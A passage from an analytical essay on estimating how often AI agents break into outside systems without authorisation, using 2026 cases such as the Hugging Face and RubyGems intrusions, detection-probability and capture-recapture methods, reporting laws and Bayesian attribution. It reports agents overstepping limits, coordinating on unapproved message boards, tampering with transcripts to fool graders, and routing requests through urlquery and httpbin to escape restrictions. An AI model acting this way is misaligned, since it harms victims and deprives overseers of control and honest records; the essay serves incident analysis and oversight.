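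The last row shows what an analyst would expect from another period with the same amount of agent activity. Its ranges don't yet allow for chance variation in that new period. Counting agents gives a range of 660 to 760, which is far too precise, because the next period might contain no attack or one with 5,000 agents. Counting causes gives a range whose top is 14 times its bottom, which much better reflects how little we know.

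Statisticians have a standard way to correct for this kind of clustering. If n agents share a situation and the correlation between any two agents' outcomes is ρ, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. METR identified 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined in. Even with a correlation of only 0.1, 533 agents are worth about ten independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth two. The true correlation was probably high, because participation jumped from about 20% to over 90% once one agent had shown the others a way in.

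Separate incidents can also share a cause. Irregular's tests produced cases at several AI companies, so one mistake by a contractor may appear in the record as independent failures by its clients. Adding Anthropic's fourth incident and one case each for Google and Meta would raise the number of incidents in the table from five to eight, but would add between zero and three causes, depending on how many incidents share a cause.

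Cases can also depend on each other over time, because one intrusion can make the next more likely. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had trained during the weeks when an earlier message board was available, which may have taught it to look for one. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the software server, and used them to regain administrator access.

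Training that rewards cheating may be a shared cause of intrusions at different companies. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles in unapproved ways, and that this behaviour increased during one of the training runs behind the research model. Anthropic tested the idea by deliberately training a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic's publicly available models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. If every developer trains on some tasks like these, intrusions could become more frequent at all of them as models become more capable, and less frequent if developers fix the tasks.

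Anthropic also thinks hacking tests are unusually likely to cause such incidents, because they reward persistence and creative ways round obstacles, and companies run them many thousands of times. Companies had also switched off safeguards in most of the documented runs. The cases show that agents from more than one company have broken into outside organisations that nobody chose as targets. They therefore provide very little evidence about how often agents with normal safeguards do this in everyday use.

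An investigator setting a prior should count the organisations breached, because sources like Verizon also count each victim's breach separately. The Hugging Face attack had at least three victims: Hugging Face itself, a customer whose application on the cloud service Modal was broken into, and the owner of a storage account that the agents used to hold stolen data. Adding three victims from Anthropic's review, the Australian portal, and at least one each from Anthropic's fourth incident, Google and Meta brings the total to about ten. It would be more than 100 if all of OpenAI's notices reflected breaches. The uncertainty around the prior should still reflect the much smaller number of causes.

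### By-product or loss of control?

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a by-product of its tests. Anthropic likewise found no evidence that a model was pursuing a goal of its own in its six runs, and said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. In a harsher assessment a month later, Anthropic still blamed poor operational security, but also said that its models had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

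Others argue that the Hugging Face agents' coordination and concealment already amount to a loss of control, whatever the agents were trying to achieve. Stuart Russell has similarly said that OpenAI lost control of much of its computing infrastructure. A company has lost control of its agents if it can't direct or stop them, even if the agents have no aims of their own. OpenAI's agents set up channels the company hadn't approved, gave each other assignments and waited when other agents told them to. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions.

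I think "loss of control" fairly describes the days when OpenAI didn't know what the agents were doing, even though it could have shut them down at any time and did stop the tests once it understood what was happening. I also think "by-product" fairly describes the motive. An analyst can accept both descriptions, as long as they don't then count the attack as self-directed.

The concealment is weaker evidence of independent aims than it first appears. In the cases METR saw, agents that tampered with their transcripts always said they did so to fool the automated grader. Agents also frequently worked out how to avoid automated security checks, but they rarely wrote about hiding from people. Exceptions included an agent that gave malicious code a harmless-sounding description when submitting it to Hugging Face. METR's reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol is a particular problem here because a model inclined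 to excuse other agents would probably miss the worst examples.

The by-product explanation accounts less well for the agents' willingness to help each other. Of the 100 agents METR classified, about a fifth gave helping other agents or the group as a reason for joining the attack, and two-thirds wanted shared infrastructure or credentials. Some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results might help the rest. OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the causes of the incident. It quotes one agent that wrote "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary", which a coder would have to classify as no longer working on its assigned task.

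Even so, the group was mostly trying to beat the test OpenAI had given its members, so "unsanctioned intrusion" still seems the right category. That category would fit much less well if agents had gathered access and credentials for a purpose unrelated to any test.

Some sceptics distrust the developers' account because an AI company can benefit from a story about how powerful its models are. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's disclosure was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". It is reasonable to discount phrases such as "warning shot" for this reason, but the evidence for the intrusion doesn't come only from OpenAI. Hugging Face had already replaced some of the stolen credentials that OpenAI later found in its agents' files, and METR read the agents' messages directly.

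The clearest sign of a self-directed attack would be an agent that continues after its task has ended. The Hugging Face case is a poor test of this because many of the agents, including all the main coordinators METR identified, stopped running before the attack was over and so could not have continued. Anthropic's cases are slightly more informative. Anthropic reports that Claude worked only on its assigned task, never copied itself elsewhere and never deliberately tried to escape its test environment. But there were only six runs, so the chance of self-directed behaviour during an intrusion could still be as high as 39% (the exact 95% upper bound).

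## Cases that go unseen or unreported

The public count of unsanctioned intrusions was still zero on 1 July 2026. It did not include the June break-in at the Australian Medicare statistics portal or three earlier cases. One Claude model had broken into outside systems in January and another in April, and OpenAI's agents had flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May.

OpenAI has since set up a public page of cases in which its models did things nobody had authorised. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the page listed 19 incidents by mid-October. The earliest dates from January, and most are from May or June. Not all of them are break-ins, but none of the spring incidents were on the public record at the start of July.

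### When each case came to light

The table gives the dates for the better-documented cases. A dash means that the published accounts used here give no date.

| Case | Date in 2026 | Who noticed first | Traced to AI agents | Victim told | AI cause made public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Anthropic, in August | August | — | 9 September |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 24 July | 27 July (one not yet reached) | 30 July |
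| RubyGems | 5 May–18 June | RubyGems, by 12 May | By 11 September | By 11 September, by outside researchers | 11 September |
| University of New Mexico and Data USA (attempts) | 25–28 May | Transluce | By 23 September | — | 23 September |
| US Department of Education (attempt) | 17 June | Transluce | By 25 September | 25 September | By 30 September |
| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI | By 10 September | 10 September | 23 September |
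| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | By 21 July | Noticed it itself | 21 July |

The Hugging Face attack became public as an AI case ten days after it began. Every other row took about three months or more from the earliest event to become public as an AI case, and Anthropic's January incident took about eight months.

Even these delays are probably underestimates, because the table contains only cases that somebody eventually found. A break-in from May that is discovered in 2027 will lengthen the average, but nobody can include it yet. However, OpenAI now monitors all its training and evaluation traffic for this behaviour, and its delays seem to be shrinking. Its disclosure page already included an incident from 6 October when Forlini wrote about it ten days later. The emails that an agent prepared to copy in secret became public on 18 November, a few weeks after the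 event, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*.

Disclosure dates can also mislead readers about when incidents happened. A plot of these cases by publication date would show a wave of intrusions that began in July and peaked in September, but most of them happened in May and June.

### How a case drops out of the record

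The detection probability d, the chance that a case reaches the public record, has three parts:

d = P(someone notices) × P(they trace it to an agent, if they notice) × P(they make it public, if they trace it)

If each step succeeds half the time, only one case in eight becomes public. The 2026 cases include failures at every step.

Victims may not notice a break-in by an AI because it looks like any other. Claude got in through weak passwords and unprotected entry points, which simple bots also try all day. By the time Anthropic published its July disclosure, it had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The package registry PyPI automatically removed the malicious package that Mythos 5 published there, but automatic removal doesn't identify the author.

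On 12 May, RubyGems suspended new registrations and described the traffic it was receiving as a denial-of-service attack, an attempt to overwhelm its servers. Security companies named the campaign GemStuffer but couldn't work out its purpose, because the packages were fetching pages from British local government sites that anyone could read. Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, used the packages themselves to trace the campaign to OpenAI. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and what they did resembled tasks that OpenAI's agents had been doing elsewhere. OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*.

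In June an analyst would have attributed GemStuffer to criminals, leaving it out of the count of unsanctioned intrusions by AI agents and inflating the count of attacks by people. One such mistake hardly affects a base rate drawn from 20,000 breaches, but it can matter a lot in a narrow reference class. If agents caused two of ten large attacks on software registries and the analyst attributes one of the two to criminals, the agents' measured share falls from 20% to 10%.

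The company running the agents is best placed to trace an intrusion, but only if its staff recognise the signs. In May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents using an improvised message board and getting onto the internet. The team disallowed the internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the internal software server, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. When the server failed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, fixed what it had found and resumed testing three days later. The Hugging Face attack followed within the week. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

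Anthropic's logs contained evidence of a January break-in for about six months before anyone looked for it. The company began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had identified three other incidents by the next day. It missed the January break-in because it had relied on an AI agent to search the logs, and the agent overlooked a set of transcripts. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that staff found the transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. The original search therefore found three of at least four incidents in Anthropic's files.

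Discoveries depend on each other. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, which led to OpenAI's disclosure, which led to Anthropic's search. If Hugging Face had missed them, Anthropic might still not have looked. A month without new disclosures could therefore mean that agents have stopped breaking into systems, or that nobody has had a reason to check.

Outside reviewers can identify unseen or unreported incidents only if they can examine the period when those incidents occurred. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI set the dates for its investigation as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the events of May.

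Finally, a company may know about a case and not publish it. In May and June, OpenAI's agents left about 18,000 posts on a little-used German wiki, where they shared answers and ways around their restrictions. According to *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, OpenAI employees found out and the activity collapsed a day later. The public learned of it on 4 September. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, the blogger Simon Willison (2026) gives two possible reasons why OpenAI had not told RubyGems about the attack. Either its staff still couldn't find the attack in their own logs, or they knew and chose not to say. Better log searches would help only in the first case. Willison also quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki posts for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face.

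OpenAI told ITPro that it reviews cases in order of their impact on third parties, and that the field has no clear standard for reporting this kind of behaviour. Starting with the worst cases is reasonable, but it means minor intrusions are recorded last, if at all.

### What outsiders found from public traces

Some of the best evidence comes from people with no access to the companies' logs. They could find it because the agents got around their restrictions through other websites. The agents had a tool for reading web pages but weren't supposed to post anything or run programs online, so they used those sites to do it for them.

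*Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs one method an agent used to get data from a website. The agent wrote a small program and packed it into a link to httpbin, a testing service that turns the contents of a link into a web page. It then submitted the link to urlquery.net, a security service that opens suspicious links in a real browser and records what happens. The browser ran the program, which fetched data from the target site and copied it into a part of the page such as the title. The agent could then read the data in urlquery's report. Many of these reports are public, so anyone else could read them too.

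Transluce, a non-profit research lab, searched records on urlquery.net and found tens of thousands of queries that apparently came from agents, according to *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). Most were attempts to collect public data. In three cases, agents that couldn't get what they were looking for tried to exploit security flaws, at the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. These attempts were few, and none appears to have worked. At New Mexico, agents looking for a photograph sent seven probes, according to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*.

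Cable and colleagues linked two of the three cases to the agents on the German wiki through their shared targets, tactics and timing. They also found good evidence that agents were using urlquery as early as 6 March, and weaker evidence from November 2025. In the March case, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics requested the data directly, then tried a service that converts web pages to text, then embedded a program in a web address.

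A week later, the lab reported on records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that agents had used in much the same way. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) gives its strongest attribution for requests to the US Department of Education. On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to one of the department's sites, including a crude attempt to make the database return more than it should. The school year, type of bullying and four states in the requests matched a question in a public benchmark for web research. More than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those fitted the question. This is good evidence that the agents were doing a research task and that nobody had asked them to hack the department. The department said it had seen no impact on its services.

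The evidence was weaker for Library and Archives Canada, where 13 of 899 requests carried attacks. The tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Cable and colleagues did not confidently attribute the attacks to the company. Transluce has since published further cases in which it does not know the model or the operator.

Majid and colleagues, from the company Asymmetric Security, spent 48 hours examining the same kind of public data. They found that agents had reached several test versions of websites, including one at the Australian health institute, and that some of these returned data. As far as they know, all the returned data was public. But records of some of the agents' methods had been erased or were inaccessible, so they couldn't rule out that agents had accessed sensitive information.

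Outsiders can miss a successful break-in because they see only part of what the agents did. The public reports leave out private urlquery scans and anything an agent sends directly to a victim, and only the developer has the agents' written reasoning. Researchers also search for "oai" labels and familiar targets, so they tend to find cases that resemble the ones already known. An agent from another company that left no label and used its own internet connection would be much harder to find. The public traces are evidence that agents tried to break into sites during ordinary research, but they can't be used to work out the total number of cases.

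### Dividing by the detection probability

The simplest correction is to divide the number of known cases by the detection probability, d. If the public knows of ten intrusions and a quarter of all intrusions become public, the estimated total is 10/0.25 = 40. The estimate is 20 if d is one-half and 100 if d is one-tenth, or 0.1% to 0.5% of 20,000 breaches.

This works only if the analyst can estimate d. A company could measure part of it by hiding staged intrusions in its own logs. If reviewers found 15 out of 20, the estimated chance of noticing an intrusion would be about 75%, with a 95% interval of 51% to 91%. The company would still have to estimate the other two steps. When the count is zero, as it is for self-directed attacks, dividing by d always gives zero, so the analyst has to use the upper bound for imperfect detection instead.

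### Capture-recapture

Ecologists can estimate a total without knowing d in advance. To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them and release them. Later they catch a second sample and count how many are marked. If a fifth of the second sample is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the fish in the lake. Epidemiologists do the same with two lists of patients.

For intrusions, the lists could be the cases that companies disclose and the cases that outsiders find. Let n₁ and n₂ be the lengths of the two lists, m the number of cases on both, and N the unknown total. If the lists are independent, the share of the outsiders' cases that companies also disclosed, m/n₂, estimates the share of all cases that companies disclosed, n₁/N. Rearranging gives

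N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose companies have disclosed 12 intrusions, outsiders have found 10, and 4 are on both lists. The public then knows of 18 different intrusions. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30, so about 12 remain unseen, and the combined detection probability is 18/30, or 60%.

With an overlap this small, chance can change the estimate a lot. A version of the formula for small samples, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, gives about 28, with an approximate 95% interval from 18, the number of cases already known, to 41. Mistakes in matching the lists also affect the estimate. If the analyst misses one match, the overlap drops to three and the original formula gives 40.

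Separate incidents are difficult to count. The New York Times counted the Medicare break-in and the three attempts Transluce found as four incidents, according to Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026). Cable and colleagues thought the Australian government's announcement probably overlapped with their Australian case.

### When the lists are not independent

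The formula can badly underestimate the total if cases on one list are more likely to end up on the other. Suppose there were 50 intrusions in all. Working separately, companies find ten and outsiders find ten, with two in common. The estimate is 10 × 10 / 2 = 50, which is correct. The companies then read the outsiders' reports, confirm two more of those cases and add them to their own list. The lists now have 12 and ten cases with four in common, as in the first example, and the estimate drops to 30. If the companies confirm all of the outsiders' cases, it drops to 18, the number of cases already found.

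Some intrusions are also easier for everyone to find, which can make the formula's estimate too low even when neither group has copied from the other. Suppose there are 100 intrusions, of which 20 are noisy and 80 are quiet. Each list catches half of the noisy ones and one in 40 of the quiet ones, so each has 12 cases. The lists share about five, nearly all noisy. The formula gives 12 × 12 / 5, or about 29, instead of 100.

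The estimate can also be too high. Suppose the true total is 30 and the lists are the same as in the first example. If the companies decide not to disclose three of the four shared cases because outsiders have already published them, the companies' list shrinks to nine and the overlap to one. The estimate then rises to 90.

The real lists from 2026 depend on each other. OpenAI confirmed cases after outsiders published them, Transluce used the German wiki to identify agents elsewhere, and Asymmetric re-examined an attack that Transluce had reported. In November OpenAI agreed to give Transluce, METR and two other organisations access to its internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This should improve detection, but it will make their lists less independent of the company's. Most of these links increase the overlap between lists, so a capture-recapture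 estimate from the current record is more likely to be too low than too high.

A better pair of lists would come from people who rarely talk to each other. One such pair might be an insurer's list of breaches with unexplained intruders and the developers' logs. But the insurer would have to share details of each attack, and the developers would have to search their logs for matches.

### Counting too much

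Some errors make the number of intrusions too high, and the simplest is counting traffic as intrusions. The Department of Education received more than 200,000 requests, but the evidence of hacking is one crude type of attack that failed. Agents also used at least ten other websites as message boards, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (2026), but they spammed those sites without hacking them.

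Evidence that an AI wrote something can also mislead. A text detector classified the RubyGems packages it checked as entirely AI-generated, but criminals also use AI to write malicious code. Someone who wanted to blame OpenAI could even have planted the "oai" labels, though the similarity to known tasks made that unlikely and OpenAI's confirmation ruled it out.

One event can also appear in the news as two. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a "second OpenAI agent incident" in late July, involving a customer of the cloud company Modal. The agents had used that customer's exposed system as a base for attacking Hugging Face. A count of victims should list the customer separately, but a count of incidents should treat this as part of the Hugging Face attack already listed.

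The meaning of an incident count can change as people repeat it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". In its press statement, the same office called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. A reader could easily take the second version to mean 80 attacks on outsiders.

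California benefits from a high count of incidents because it is asking a court to declare OpenAI a public nuisance. It also argues that the full extent is unknown because OpenAI hasn't been open about it. OpenAI benefits from a low count of its own incidents, but also from other companies having them. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press, for *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the lawsuit singled out the company over a challenge every major lab had identified. OpenAI confirmed the RubyGems case but said its agents had been carrying out "benign tasks". That description fits the collection of council documents but not the attempt to steal users' access keys, although RubyGems found no evidence that the attempt succeeded.

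Security companies can sell more services if customers fear a new kind of attacker. Victims may prefer to blame a new kind of AI attack for a breach that began with a weak password. Analysts should therefore give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interests, such as an AI company's admission that its agents broke into a system or a security company's finding that no AI was involved.

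### Reporting duties

Laws that require companies to report incidents could reduce the third problem, cases that a company knows about and doesn't publish. OpenAI's disclosure page is voluntary, and the company decides what goes on it. The page began with six reports in September, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026).

The European Union's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models sets reporting deadlines that start when a developer becomes aware of an incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives the deadlines as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, not to the public. An abandoned wiki full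 of agents' posts doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack might qualify on the second ground, but the Medicare break-in probably wouldn't. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary that doesn't name the companies.

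New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after they determine that one occurred.

These deadlines do little to reveal cases that nobody has found. On 26 June an OpenAI model paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet, and the company discovered this in September, so even a 72-hour deadline would have produced no report before then. To improve the count, the laws would also have to require developers to search their logs and report intrusions that caused little harm.

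To estimate a rate, an analyst needs the number of runs as well as the number of incidents. A report under California's law must give the date of the incident, a short description, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. It doesn't have to give the number of runs the developer searched. Anthropic's review was so useful because it included that number.

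## Working out the odds for a particular incident

An investigator has to convert a per-run rate, such as Anthropic's, into a share of the breaches that similar victims notice before applying it to one unexplained breach.

### From a rate per run to a share of incidents

For one kind of incident at one kind of target,

share = (runs × rate per run × chance that the victim notices) / all noticed incidents of that kind

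The formula counts the runs in a year that bring an agent into contact with such targets. The denominator includes the agents' intrusions as well as all others. The formula includes the chance of noticing a breach because people call an investigator only after they notice one. The other two parts of the detection probability, the chances of tracing a case to an agent and of publishing it, matter only if the analyst took the rate per run from public cases.

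Here are invented inputs for two kinds of target.

| | AI platforms | Power utilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs that reach them in a year | 4 million | 10,000 |
| Unsanctioned intrusions per run | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Chance that the victim notices | 50% | 50% |
| Noticed intrusions by agents | 2 | 0.005 |
| All noticed breaches | 40 | 200 |
| **Share** | **5%** | **0.0025%** |

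The share of breaches caused by agents is 2,000 times as high for AI platforms as for utilities, although agents go astray equally often per run in both columns. This is because agents reach AI platforms 400 times as often as they reach utilities, and utilities have five times as many breaches. If agents worldwide complete 10 million runs and victims notice 20,000 breaches, the overall share is 0.025%, which is 200 times too low for the AI platforms and ten times too high for the utilities.

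The 50% may be too high. A ransomware gang announces itself, but an agent that reads a file and leaves may go unnoticed, as happened to two of Anthropic's victims. If victims noticed only 5% of agents' intrusions, the AI platforms' share would fall from 5% to about 0.5%.

The conversion can also show that a rate is impossibly high. The highest estimate derived earlier from AISI's tests was one intrusion in 1,400 runs. At that rate, 4 million runs would produce about 1,400 noticed intrusions at AI platforms, but in this example the platforms notice only 40 breaches of any kind.

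For an outage, the investigator counts the runs in which an agent could change the victim's live systems. If there were none, the investigator can rule out an agent mishap. This would be a quick first check after failures like those of November 2026.

### Weighting the reference classes

An analyst can draw on five comparison groups for these inputs.

| Reference class | What it measures | Effect on the estimate | Main bias | Weight it deserves |
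| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All breaches and outages | How common the ordinary causes are | Lowers it for AI platforms, raises it for targets agents rarely reach | No category for AI acting on its own | High for a typical company, low for an AI platform |
| Human-directed AI attacks | How often people break in with agents | Lowers it once the logs show an AI at work | Careless operators get caught more often | None in the mix, but it sets the odds of the main rival |
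| Agent mishaps | How often agents override limits | Raises it, mostly for outages and lost data | No count of the runs that went well | High where agents can change live systems, low for break-ins |
| Evaluations | How often models attack in chosen scenarios | Raises it | Provocative tasks, with filters often off | Low, unless another laboratory's test could be the source |
| Confirmed intrusions | How often AI companies' agents broke into outside systems | Raises it for sites useful to an agent | Few separate causes, mostly from hacking tests | High for an AI platform, low elsewhere |

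METR's collection of 44 incidents, in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, doesn't fit neatly into one row. The Decoder reports that it includes escapes from test environments, faked results and attempts to cover tracks. There is no rate to calculate from it without the number of runs, but it can help in judging how an agent acting unasked might behave.

To combine the classes for a breach at an AI platform, the analyst first converts each into a share. The widest class has about ten known intrusions in 20,000 breaches, or 0.05%. The invented breakdown of mishaps gave one intrusion in a million runs, which becomes 5% in the table above. The middle estimate from AISI's tests, one in 4 million runs, becomes 1.25%.

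For confirmed intrusions, suppose AI companies run 2 million hacking tests a year. At Anthropic's rate of 2.1 incidents per 100,000 runs, that makes 42 incidents. One of the eight incidents counted earlier hit an AI platform, so suppose one in eight of the 42 does too. If victims notice half of those, the share is 2.6 in 40, or 6.6%. This may be too high, since 42 incidents is several times the number on public record for 2026.

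| Reference class | Share it suggests | Middle weights | Weights favouring the widest class | Weights favouring confirmed cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All breaches | 0.05% | 30% | 70% | 10% |
| Agent mishaps | 5% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Evaluations | 1.25% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Confirmed intrusions | 6.6% | 50% | 10% | 70% |
| **Weighted mix** | | **3.9%** | **1.3%** | **5.2%** |

The result varies by a factor of four, almost entirely because of how the weight is split between the widest class and confirmed intrusions. Each ten points of weight shifted from the former to the latter adds about 0.65 percentage points to the result. The weight on evaluations has little effect.

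The same weights would work badly for a power utility. The widest class gives 0.05%, which is 20 times the figure from the utility's own exposure and would dominate the average. For a target that agents rarely reach, it is better to estimate the exposure directly than to average across classes.

### What people knew between 16 and 21 July

For five days in July 2026, the public knew that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face but not whose agent it was. The answer is now known, so the case is a good test of the method.

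Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, contained these facts:

- An autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion, with many thousands of actions over a weekend.
- The software appeared to be based on a tool for security research, and the model was unknown.
- The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Public models and datasets showed no sign of tampering.
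- It had used decoy activity, and had kept moving the channel through which it controlled the machines it had broken into.
- Hugging Face had told the police. It did not mention a ransom demand.

Most commentators assumed that a person was behind the attack. Underhill (2026), in *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, wrote of "attackers" who had used an agent. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* noted that nobody had publicly attributed the attack, and discussed it alongside criminals and state hackers building AI tools. ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026) covered an argument about safety filters. Commercial models had refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack, and the investor David Sacks, who advises the US president on technology, complained that such restrictions put American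 models at a disadvantage to Chinese ones.

Hugging Face suggested the model was either a jailbroken commercial one or a freely downloadable one without restrictions. It left out the true explanation, that a developer was running its own model with the filters off, and omitting an explanation has the same effect as giving it a prior probability of zero.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have considered it either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. (Simon Willison's timeline puts this on 16 July.)

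### The odds on 16 July

If Hugging Face is right that an agent carried out the attack, we can consider four explanations: criminals using agents, a state using agents, a researcher's tool that went beyond its intended targets, and a company's own agents.

As of 15 July, the best-known AI-run attacks were two that Anthropic had described in 2025, one by a criminal and one by a group it linked to the Chinese state. Together they had a little over 20 known victims. If we count, say, 22 cases with no unsanctioned intrusions, the Jeffreys prior gives about a 2% chance that the next case will be one. This estimate is rough because two operators account for all 22 cases, and the other priors below are rougher still.

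Each clue gets a likelihood ratio relative to criminals, who therefore always score 1. All of these ratios are judgements for illustration.

| | Criminals | A state | A researcher's stray tool | A company's own agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Prior on 15 July** | 70% | 25% | 3% | 2% |
| Software based on a security-research tool | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| No ransom demand mentioned | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
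| Internal data taken, public models untouched | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Decoys and a moving control channel | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Thousands of actions in a weekend | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ratios multiplied | 1 | 4 | 3.2 | 12 |
| **Probability on 16 July** | 34% | 49% | 5% | 12% |

Each figure in the last row is the prior multiplied by the combined ratio, then divided by the total. For a company's own agents, that is 2 × 12 = 24, divided by 203.6.

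So an analyst with these inputs would have suspected a state first and given the true explanation about one chance in eight. That probability was still low, but it was six times what it had been a day earlier. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the clues are independent given each explanation, but the second and third overlap somewhat, since an intruder who wants money is more likely both to demand it and to go after customers' data.

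On 20 July, before the cause of the Hugging Face breach came out, OpenAI described another incident in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). This incident had no direct connection to Hugging Face, but it showed that a company's agents could get onto the internet without being asked to. An analyst who responded by tripling the odds that a company's own agents caused the breach would have raised the probability from 12% to 29%.

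### The same evidence in December

Suppose another AI platform published an identical disclosure in December 2026. The weighted mix put unsanctioned intrusions at 3.9% of breaches at such platforms. Suppose also that people directing agents cause another 12%, which is six times their rough share of all breaches, because these platforms hold models and computing power that attackers want. If the victim knows that an agent broke in, the chance that nobody told it to is then 3.9 / (3.9 + 12), or about 25%. That could be split into roughly 20% for a company's own agents and 5% for a researcher's tool.

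| | Criminals | A state | A researcher's stray tool | A company's own agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior in December | 50% | 25% | 5% | 20% |
| Ratios multiplied | 1 | 4 | 3.2 | 12 |
| **Probability after the disclosure** | 12% | 25% | 4% | 59% |

The same clues now make a company's own agents the leading explanation. Criminals now use ARTEX, which began as a security-testing tool, so a research tool is weaker evidence of a researcher or a developer, and its ratio might fall from 4 to 2. Decoys are no longer strong evidence against agents acting unasked, because METR found such agents tampering with records to fool a grader. Doubling the two ratios for decoys, to 0.4 and 1, happens to cancel the first change exactly.

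These priors suit a new breach. Applying them to the July attack would count it twice, because they are partly based on it. They also depend heavily on the invented 12%. If human-directed attacks made up only 2% of breaches at AI platforms, roughly their share elsewhere, the prior probability that nobody told the agent to attack would be 66%.

### Clues that separate the explanations

A ransom demand is a much stronger clue than the lack of one. Suppose half of criminal break-ins lead to a demand that the victim mentions within days, compared with one in 1,000 break-ins of other kinds. A mentioned demand then favours criminals by 500 to 1, while the lack of one favours the other kinds by only 2 to 1, the ratio used above. That ratio should grow only slowly as more days pass without a mention of a demand.

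The data an intruder chose to access can be decisive evidence if the victim describes it in enough detail. On 16 July, the public knew only that "internal datasets" were involved. On 27 July, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gave a detailed reconstruction. Drawing on it, Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* that the only customer content the agents accessed was solutions to ExploitGym tasks, in five datasets. OpenAI's later technical report adds private files from CyberGym, another hacking benchmark. A thief or spy with that much access would be unlikely to take only benchmark material.

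In a summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face concluded that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on a test. Hugging Face already knew by then what OpenAI had been running, so its conclusion isn't independent confirmation. But the list of files would have been just as informative a fortnight earlier, and people outside both companies had some of the evidence. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, written by a security vendor, reports that the vendor's monitoring found 544 of the agent's files in two public repositories and retrieved 510 of them. The upload times run from 11 to 12 July, and the files included stolen data that was largely intact.

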